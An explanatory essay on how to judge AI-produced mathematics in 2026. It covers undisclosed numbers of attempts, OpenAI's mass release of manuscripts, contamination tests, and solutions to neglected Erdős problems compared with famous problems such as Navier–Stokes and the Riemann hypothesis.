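OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes its contents as "a selection of ten results". For each problem, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. The results include a better upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. The announcement does not give the number of problems the model tried.

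Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. OpenAI had not disclosed how many there were, what they cost or how much people had helped. Harvey called the denominator, the total number of attempts, "the missing number".

In September a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour, "word on the math streets of SF", that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. The figure is plausible, but the rumour had no named source.

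OpenAI's $2,000 figure for computing cost also leaves out the failures, because it covers only the tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions. Willison (2026) took the figure as the cost of each problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests that it covers all ten. He added that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent such sums on without solving them.

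A reader would infer from the announcement that each solution cost $200, since ten cost $2,000. If the rumour is true and each of the 500 attempts cost $200, OpenAI would have spent $100,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, which is fifty times as much. The true multiple could be higher, since a model that finds nothing may keep going until its budget runs out. Even $10,000 would be cheap for a result of this kind.

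Reporting bias also affected a comparison between companies. Harvey relayed a statement from Anthropic's Levent Alpöge that Claude Fable, a publicly available model, had reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Harvey thought this weakened the idea that Astra had crossed a threshold alone. That is reasonable, but the figure doesn't measure Claude's success rate on open problems, because an AI system had already solved all ten. It also doesn't fairly measure the gap between the two models, because the list contains only Astra's successes, and a list of Claude's successes might have put Claude ahead.

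### A search across the Millennium problems

A month later OpenAI disclosed much more about the search behind its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. OpenAI set its newest internal model to work on all the ones still open and a few other important problems.

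One of the easier problems was a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the big problems, so it moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The final group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

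OpenAI settled on Navier–Stokes partly because the search was already going well there. People also guided the search by assigning some groups to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Later, they passed the most useful ideas from each group to the rest.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. About 130 billion of these, a little over two-fifths, went into Navier–Stokes, the announced problem. Readers can use these figures to estimate the cost of the whole search, which they could not do for the ten results of August. They still can't calculate a success rate, because OpenAI moved its agents off the other Millennium problems within days, and it's unclear whether attempts abandoned that quickly should count as failures.

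### The release of 6 October 2026

By 21 September, the same internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Two weeks later, after taking some advice from that group of mathematicians, the company published the largest collection of AI-generated mathematics so far.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. Headlines used that number, but several manuscripts can deal with the same problem, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem. It also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). For the first time, outsiders could compare one of OpenAI's large batches of results with the number of problems the model had been given.

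The rate is 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. (Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but would count some problems more than once.) Many of the 372 are not complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release and reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. For example, the model might have proved a conjecture for only one dimension when it was stated for all of them. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of problems.

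| | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

A fair summary is that the model fully solved about 6% of the problems and made some publishable progress on another 3%. The row for Lean overlaps with the others because a result about a special case can also have a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is a small task for some results. The Lean statement of the best-known result, which limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

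OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics.

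The three withdrawals out of 722 can't yet serve as an error rate, because few people can have read much of the collection in four days. About 216 of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof. If the model had written a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it could not solve, roughly a tenth of the 372 results would be wrong. The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure may be far lower, but the example shows why the results without Lean proofs need closer reading than they would if OpenAI had tried only 400 problems.

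The withdrawals also show that the 372 results are not independent. One sign error forced the withdrawal of three manuscripts. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. A mistake in either would leave that proof incomplete.

OpenAI addressed the remaining items on Tao's list unevenly. On human guidance, Dent (2026) noted in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, these results owe little to people steering the model or picking the best of many runs. But outsiders can read the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and have to rely on OpenAI's description for the other 362. The result about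 the zeta function did not follow the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred from this that it had taken far more computing.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful service for subscribers. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the price of that at $100 to $1,000. This average again covers only the successes. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem with a result. The price per result would then be about eleven times higher, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

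### The earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues observed that 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, was lower than "the 45% rate" from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two percentages almost certainly refer to different sets of problems, so the difference does not show that the model had got worse within a month or that OpenAI had exaggerated in September.

The 45% most likely comes from a chart that OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. According to *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), by the Chinese business news service Yicai, the chart showed that the internal model's highest pass rate on a selected set of open mathematics problems was close to 48%, nearly three times Astra's best. So the 45% was probably a share of that selected set, while the 9.3% is a share of the much larger collection that OpenAI tried by October. The difference between 45% and 48% could come from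 how people read the chart, or from different versions of a model that was still in training.

A company may have good reasons for selecting problems, such as wanting questions that are clearly stated, or hard enough to separate two models but not so hard that both score zero. A chart like this is useful for comparing the internal model with Astra, since both faced the same problems. But the internal model's 48% is a poor guide to how it would do on open problems in general, because the figure depends heavily on which ones OpenAI picked.

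Astra's results show how large that effect can be. Astra solved about 16% of OpenAI's selected set, if the internal model's best rate was nearly three times Astra's. But Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each. The budgets and the exact versions of the model may also have differed, so the choice of problems need not explain the whole gap. Epoch AI had this difficulty in mind when it assembled its own collection of open problems, and its *About FrontierMath* says that a fixed set can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results.

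### Whether 9% is a low rate

Many people would reply that solving even 9% of open problems is astonishing, and that it is odd to dwell on the failures. Leech and colleagues, who criticize the release in other ways, call the rate "insanely impressive" and judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. According to TechSpot, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result about the zeta function would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

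This reply is largely right. A score of 9% is dismal on an exam because the examiner knows that a good student can answer every question, but nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems anyone could have solved in 2026. Some of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove with any known method. Mathematicians fail at most of the hard problems they try and seldom publish the failures, so there is no human success rate to compare with the model's. The 372 results are also valuable in themselves, since somebody who needs one of these theorems can use it regardless of how the other 3,600 attempts turned out.

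The denominator matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that got results on 372 of 4,000 problems might have had a 9.3% chance on every one of them, or a 93% chance on 400 of them and no chance on the other 3,600. In the first case more attempts would probably bring many more solutions, while in the second the model has nearly exhausted what it can do. A mathematician with a favourite unsolved problem would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but the overall rate is the same in both.

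In January, Tao found that the Erdős problems AI had solved were overwhelmingly among the easier ones, which resembles the second case. The October results look less skewed toward easy problems. They include 90 of the 500 open problems that one published ranking lists as the most important in mathematics, so the model got a result on at least 18% of that list, about twice its overall rate. However, AI systems drew up the ranking, and it measures importance rather than difficulty. A famous problem may have a short solution that everyone missed.

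The models certainly improved a great deal between January and October, but comparing the two figures doesn't measure that improvement, because they cover different models and different problems. The January figure, one or two per cent, is for public models on Erdős problems. The October figure, nine per cent, is for a private model on a much broader collection that OpenAI assembled itself, and it includes partial results. The October figure for full solutions alone is about six per cent.

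## Neglected problems and answers already in print

A success rate counts every solved problem equally, whether or not mathematicians had tried hard to solve it. An announcement that AI has solved a problem "open for 50 years" can be true and still describe a modest achievement. People may have neglected the problem, or somebody may already have published the answer, or most of it, without anyone connecting it to the problem. The Erdős problems include well-documented examples of both.

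### Fifty years without much effort

Erdős asked thousands of questions in papers and letters, and offered prizes from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how important or difficult he thought each question was. Bloom began collecting the questions in early 2023 because he had trouble tracking which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he wondered whether modern techniques could clear up many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". He evidently thought many might be fairly easy with the right tools.

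Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain that the label "open" on his website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, so a problem can be labelled open even if nobody has tried to solve it.

By January 2026 Terence Tao had started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, with several warnings about how to read it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises them. Some of the problems are vastly harder than others, and mathematicians have paid little attention to many of the easy ones. If an AI system solves one of these after 50 years, it's wrong to say the problem resisted half a century of human effort, because there was probably hardly any. Tao also noticed that the more of the work AI had done,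 the simpler the solution tended to be. This is partly a selection effect, because a program can go through hundreds of obscure problems without help and mostly solves those with short answers.

Bloom previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark. In the paper on their later, hand-picked set of 68 problems, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the reasons. They say the website's problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people had put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few famous problems, such as the one about equal distances.

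Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar view of their own results, attributing the fact that the problems they resolved had stayed open to "obscurity rather than difficulty". Their experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. A company has little reason to play down its own successes, so this judgement deserves some weight.

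Scores on two sets of open problems suggest that models do much better on neglected ones. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and excludes famous problems by design. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random 100, with a budget of $200 for each. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 3% on Bloom's hand-picked set with a larger budget. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems. Both tests required proofs in Lean, though proofs of the harder problems may also be harder to write in Lean.

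A solution to a neglected problem can still be useful. Experts have limited time, and Feng and colleagues think AI can already speed up the parts of mathematics that lack attention rather than ideas. But such a solution is poor evidence that a machine can do what the best mathematicians cannot.

Neglect also makes answers easier to lose. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, solutions to obscure Erdős problems go unnoticed partly because the people who find them seldom think them worth sending to a journal, and later papers seldom cite them.

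### The "unsolved" problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across Problem 339 on Bloom's website and thought it looked too straightforward to be open. In such cases he had previously searched Google until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which found one. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

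Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. His phrase "previously unsolved" was false, and "found" added to the confusion because it can mean locating an existing paper or producing a new proof.

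Some of the criticism went too far by blaming the model for a claim of originality that an executive had made. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but ChatGPT's reply to Sawhney stated that the solution was in an existing paper.

The search itself was valuable. By February 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old solutions. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems had changed status. The pace then more than quadrupled, although the website was also getting far more attention. Some of the old answers would have been very hard to find with keywords. The solution to Problem 1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős's question. Andrew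 Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call the models "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him finish a proof he was stuck on.

Headline writers continued to confuse the two kinds of success. In February, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) summarised the Scientific American article. Semafor's text mentions that the effort began as a "souped-up literature search", but its headline counts the search results as solved problems.

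Amateurs made the same mistake in good faith. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. That paper is older than the question, so Erdős had apparently overlooked his own theorem. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

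### Problems 397 and 728

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients. Write C(*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* objects from 2*k*, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers, with no number appearing twice, to be equal. There are infinitely many. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found in December 2025 that for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards,

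C(*k*) × C(2*k* − 2) × C(*M*) = C(*k* − 1) × C(2*k*) × C(*M* − 1), where *M* = 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2.

For *k* = 3 this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). A reader can check this with a calculator, since C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and 6 × 924 is exactly 3.96 times 20 × 70. The proof requires only school algebra. It works because C(*k*) divided by C(*k* − 1) is always 2(2*k* − 1)/*k*, so one can choose *M* to make everything cancel.

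GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle later found the same solution. Then somebody noticed that the supposedly open problem was almost identical to Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team, held 13 years before an AI system solved the problem. One person on a web forum that discusses the test had called the question "too easy". The forum is public, and the models may well have had the solution in their training data, but the algebra is also simple enough for a strong model to find without help.

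Barreto and Price had more success with Problem 728, which they gave to GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026. They had learned that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made a problem sound easier than it was.

Problem 728 is about factorials, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If *a* + *b* = *n*, then *a*!*b*! divides *n*! exactly. The problem asks what can happen when *a* + *b* is slightly larger than *n* and *n*! is multiplied by (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. The AI proof shows that, for any chosen multiple of the logarithm of *n*, there are infinitely many cases where *a*!*b*! still divides the result and the excess, *a* + *b* − *n*, is about as large as that multiple. The first version of the proof had small errors, which Aristotle fixed while translating it into Lean.

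Nobody found an earlier solution to Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. Tao was slightly more cautious, saying the system solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback.

The proof of Problem 728 gave mathematicians a new theorem, but it used familiar methods, as much ordinary published research does. It turns the question into one about when one binomial coefficient divides another, then deals with each prime number separately. Sothanaphan notes that this strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Barreto, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, stresses in it that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

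### From a copied proof to a new idea

Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination of open problems as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the full solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it from its training data. A model may also recombine published results and techniques in a way nobody has tried, which can be legitimate research. Other solutions go further and contain a significant new idea.

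Aletheia's correct solution to Problem 1089 was probably close to copying. Aletheia did not open the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but its working repeatedly mentions that paper's sequel. Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces material from its training without crediting the source.

But a close match does not prove that a model copied. For part of Problem 935, Aletheia used a construction that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's website, had posted in a comment on another problem's page in November 2025. The comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. Aletheia and van Doorn evidently reached the idea separately. The construction is standard among experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, which makes the coincidence less surprising.

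The proof of Problem 1196 is a stronger candidate for a new idea. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. Mathematicians who had worked on the problem had begun by restating it in terms of probability. The model kept the original formulation and reached a proof in less than a page.

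Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called this proof a "Book Proof", referring to Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs (Physics World, *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). Daniel Litt told Nature that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. The two opinions are compatible because Lichtman was praising the argument and Litt was judging the result.

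Experts often find it hard to tell how new a solution is. Looking for earlier work can take longer than checking the proof, and Feng and colleagues found it the most laborious part of their study. At one stage they counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts compared the results with the existing literature. None of the reductions was due to a mathematical error. Even the remaining four may not be new, since somebody may have known the answers years ago and thought them too minor to publish.

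The way AI writes proofs makes it harder to search for earlier solutions. Tao observes that mathematical texts written by AI often don't relate a result to earlier work, though a human author normally would. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't help either, because Lean has no record of who thought of it first.

Liu reports that after OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Outsiders can hardly settle this without access to the company's training data.

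There is also no sharp line between recombining old ideas and having a new one. Most human solutions use existing techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, one that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to work out which parts of a proof are new, so a company's description of a solution as "novel" on the day of release is provisional.

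### How researchers test for contamination

The most direct test uses problems written after the company trained the model. *MathArena* compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American qualifying contest whose 2024 questions and answers had long been online. One year's contest may be harder than another's, so the researchers also compared the models with the human contestants. A model's scores should place it at about the same rank among the students in both years.

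Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. The difference was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent contest that is less likely to be in the training data. This is good evidence that contamination had inflated the AIME scores. The best models also did very well on the 2025 papers, so the inflated scores don't mean that the ability was fake.

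New competitions can include problems that have appeared before. The same researchers searched for earlier versions of the questions and found that 8 of the 30 on the 2025 AIME, and one of the 30 on the HMMT, were already online in a similar form. Most were easier questions, and they made little difference to the overall results.

Answers to unpublished research problems can also be online already. Before releasing the first set of First Proof problems, the organisers tried them on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. Soon afterwards, a solution to one turned up online. Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine had archived.

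A second method is to alter a known problem and see whether the score falls. Testers change the names and numbers, or change a condition so that the original method no longer works. GSM-Symbolic did this with the school word problems of GSM8K, and MATH-Perturb did it with harder competition problems. A model that has memorised the answer will get the altered question wrong. But a lower score may also mean that the new version is more difficult. *MathArena* prefers entirely new problems because a model can still use a memorised method if only the numbers have changed.

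These tests date mainly from when school and contest problems could still separate good models from weak ones. By July 2026 several models had earned full marks on a new Olympiad paper, so memorised answers can no longer explain their success at that level. The numbers in open problems can seldom be changed, and the worry there is more about borrowed ideas than memorised answers.

Adamczewski tested whether access to the literature helps models by running them on 100 of the conjectures about integer sequences, with and without an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The library had no effect on the score, so a lack of access to papers was apparently not what held the models back.

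This result is weak evidence about contamination, however, because removing the library doesn't remove what the model learned from many of the same papers in training. The library also stopped at 2022, and nearly half the conjectures were about sequences with no listed literature. The stronger safeguard in this test was that the models had finished training before the first computer-checked solutions to these conjectures came out. This safeguard weakens as later models train on the published proofs, so testers will have to drop the solved conjectures when they compare new models.

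The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a much stricter version, the "AlphaZero Test", which Jiang and colleagues describe. A machine would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved this conjecture in the 1970s with some of the most advanced geometry of the time. To pass, a machine would have to invent a replacement for that theory, just as AlphaZero learned Go without human games. The test would be hard to run on today's language models, because someone would need to train one on text with the relevant mathematics removed.

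### Which fields and problems dominate

AI has contributed to some branches of mathematics much more than to others. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to the main online archive between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as help with a proof, rather than only correcting the English or writing code. The share of preprints with such a disclosure rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. The table shows selected fields.

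| Field | Papers | With a substantive AI contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% |
| Category theory | 216 | 8 | 3.7% |
| Analysis of partial differential equations | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 42 | 1.9% |

Combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, makes up about a tenth of all the papers but almost a quarter of those with a substantive AI contribution. Most Erdős problems come from combinatorics, graph theory and number theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other fields. In May 2026 Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a very abstract field that connects distant parts of mathematics.

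Differences in the models' ability are only one possible explanation. Mathematicians in some fields may be quicker to try AI or more willing to admit using it, and Jin and colleagues can't separate these causes. Bloom's website may have added to the imbalance by providing a convenient list of short, clearly stated questions in a few fields. Tests that require Lean proofs favour the same kind of question, because the definitions it needs must already be in Lean's library or be short enough to add. The larger results since August, on the six-dimensional sphere and on fluid flow, came from outside combinatorics. So the table shows where people were using AI in the summer of 2026, not the limits of what AI could do.

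The survey also found 717 records of named open problems in papers with a substantive AI contribution. The authors described 510 of these problems, or 71%, as fully resolved, with 329 conjectures proved and 181 disproved. Because of reporting bias, the 71% is not a success rate.

Many of the problems were not old. Only 329 records give the year the problem was posed. Of those problems, 92 date from before 2000 and 36 from 2026. Among the 50 oldest problems the survey lists as resolved, at least 14 are connected with Erdős.

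That list also contains results that mathematicians had settled long before, including the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, which dates from the 1950s. The recent papers presumably put the known proofs into Lean, which is useful but different from solving an open problem. Jin and colleagues had used a language model to label the papers from the authors' own descriptions, and it classified both theorems as open problems resolved with AI in 2026.

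## What the solutions of famous problems add

An obscure conjecture may have stayed open because nobody tried hard to prove it. That is much less likely for a problem that was famous before anyone gave it to an AI system. Between May and November 2026, AI systems and the people working with them solved five such problems.

### The five problems

In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has almost 2*n* such pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better, and that for large *n* the count would stay below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1, even *n*^1.01. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Liu explains that the model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements in which the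 count grows at least as fast as *n* raised to some fixed power greater than 1.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) bends the plane without changing areas, and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *x*². The conjecture says that if a polynomial map changes area or volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. In July Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a map of three variables that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables, which Liu says is the case experts mostly care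 about.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September OpenAI's agents proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Under Charles Fefferman's official statement of the prize problem, a breakdown with a smooth force counts as a solution, so OpenAI called the problem solved. Liu reserves the name "Millennium Problem" for the version without a force, which Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge settled in November with heavy use of AI.

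The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits the formula's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million. Anyone can check that case by counting, but the hypothesis implies a similar limit for every size. Technically, the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November, along with the corresponding statement for primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

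The fifth problem asks how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for grids with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, that means about a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors that may make the method useless in practice. The proof also shows that no method can have a lower exponent, so reaching 2 is impossible.

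The table compares the five cases.

| | Unit distances | Jacobian conjecture | Navier–Stokes with a force | Riemann hypothesis | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human effort | Open for 80 years | Open for 87 years | About 90 years on the general question | Open for 167 years | Decades of small improvements |
| Other attempts disclosed | No known figure | No known figure | The other open Millennium problems | A failed attempt by Claude in August | No known figure |
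| Computing cost | No known figure | No known figure | Millions of dollars | Not disclosed | No known figure |
| Human guidance | Little, by OpenAI's account | A mathematician suggested the problem; Alpöge ran the model | OpenAI staff directed about 10,000 agents | Alpöge set the direction | No known details |
| Check | Nine mathematicians | Direct calculation and a proof checker | Lean | Lean and several independent checkers | Lean; outsiders also re-proved the faster method |
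| Understanding | Good; people soon reused the method | Good; Tao explained it | Partial; specialists knew a related strategy | Nobody can explain the whole proof | Partial |

### What fame rules out

The Google DeepMind team attributed its Erdős results to the problems' "obscurity rather than difficulty". That explanation doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis or the other famous problems, which had all attracted serious attention for decades.

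Fame also makes it very unlikely that a complete answer was already in print. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians had to assume the hypothesis in thousands of published results. They would have noticed a proof, so a model could not have copied one from its training data.

People can neglect one side of a famous problem. If nearly everyone believes a conjecture, most will try to prove it, and few will spend years looking for a counterexample. The question about the six-dimensional sphere, which Alpöge and Claude answered in August, is an example. Quanta Magazine suggests that mathematicians struggled with it partly because an influential 1996 paper said that the object they needed could not exist. Experts now think that paper was wrong.

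Parts of an answer may also have been published even when the whole has not. Before the Navier–Stokes result, Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen had proved a breakdown for the simpler Euler equations, according to Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations*, and two other mathematicians had developed a strategy for the version with a force. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released its own result about the zeta function, so Claude's proof built partly on work by a competitor's model.

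### The dispute over the unit distance result

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, gave a sceptical reading of the unit distance announcement in May. Drawing partly on the computer scientist Cal Newport, he attributed the result to a patient, systematic search through parts of the problem that most mathematicians would find too exhausting. On this view, the result came more from persistence than from insight, and OpenAI's motive may have been marketing.

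Some mathematicians largely agreed. One replied that the solution was about as difficult and complex as AI's earlier solutions of less famous Erdős problems, and that it was a big event for OpenAI because this problem was famous. Thomas Bloom thought the model had succeeded partly because it followed a route that people considered too unlikely to work to be worth their time. In remarks published with the proof, Melanie Matchett Wood said she believed that similar experts would have found a counterexample if they had gathered a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they later spent studying the model's solution.

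Wood's remark is a serious qualification, but it depends on somebody having chosen the right experts and told them to look for a counterexample. In 80 years nobody had done so successfully. Deciding which unlikely route deserves the effort is a large part of research, and a machine that can try many of them has an advantage, whether or not we call it insight.

There is also evidence that the proof involved new ideas as well as patience. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider it worthy of a top journal because the method was new. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture a week after OpenAI published the result. A long search through cases would have been much harder to reuse.

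Other readers suspected that OpenAI's mathematicians had quietly tuned the system for this problem. They offered no evidence, but outsiders could not rule it out because the model was private. A few days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which makes special tuning a less important explanation. It doesn't settle the matter, because by then the conjecture was known to be false, and knowing which side to prove helps considerably.

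### Attempts on other famous problems

A company could try a hundred famous problems and announce only the two it solved. Using famous problems doesn't prevent this, but it makes the selection easier to investigate, because there are few of them and people had listed them long before AI could attempt them.

The Millennium Prize Problems are the best list of famous problems for judging AI, because they were chosen in 2000, when nobody could have picked them to suit a language model. People had solved one by the time AI systems started on the other six. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis was the second of these to be solved with AI in about three months. The resulting success rate of two out of six is for the whole industry after an unknown number of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with one model's score on a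 set of Erdős problems.

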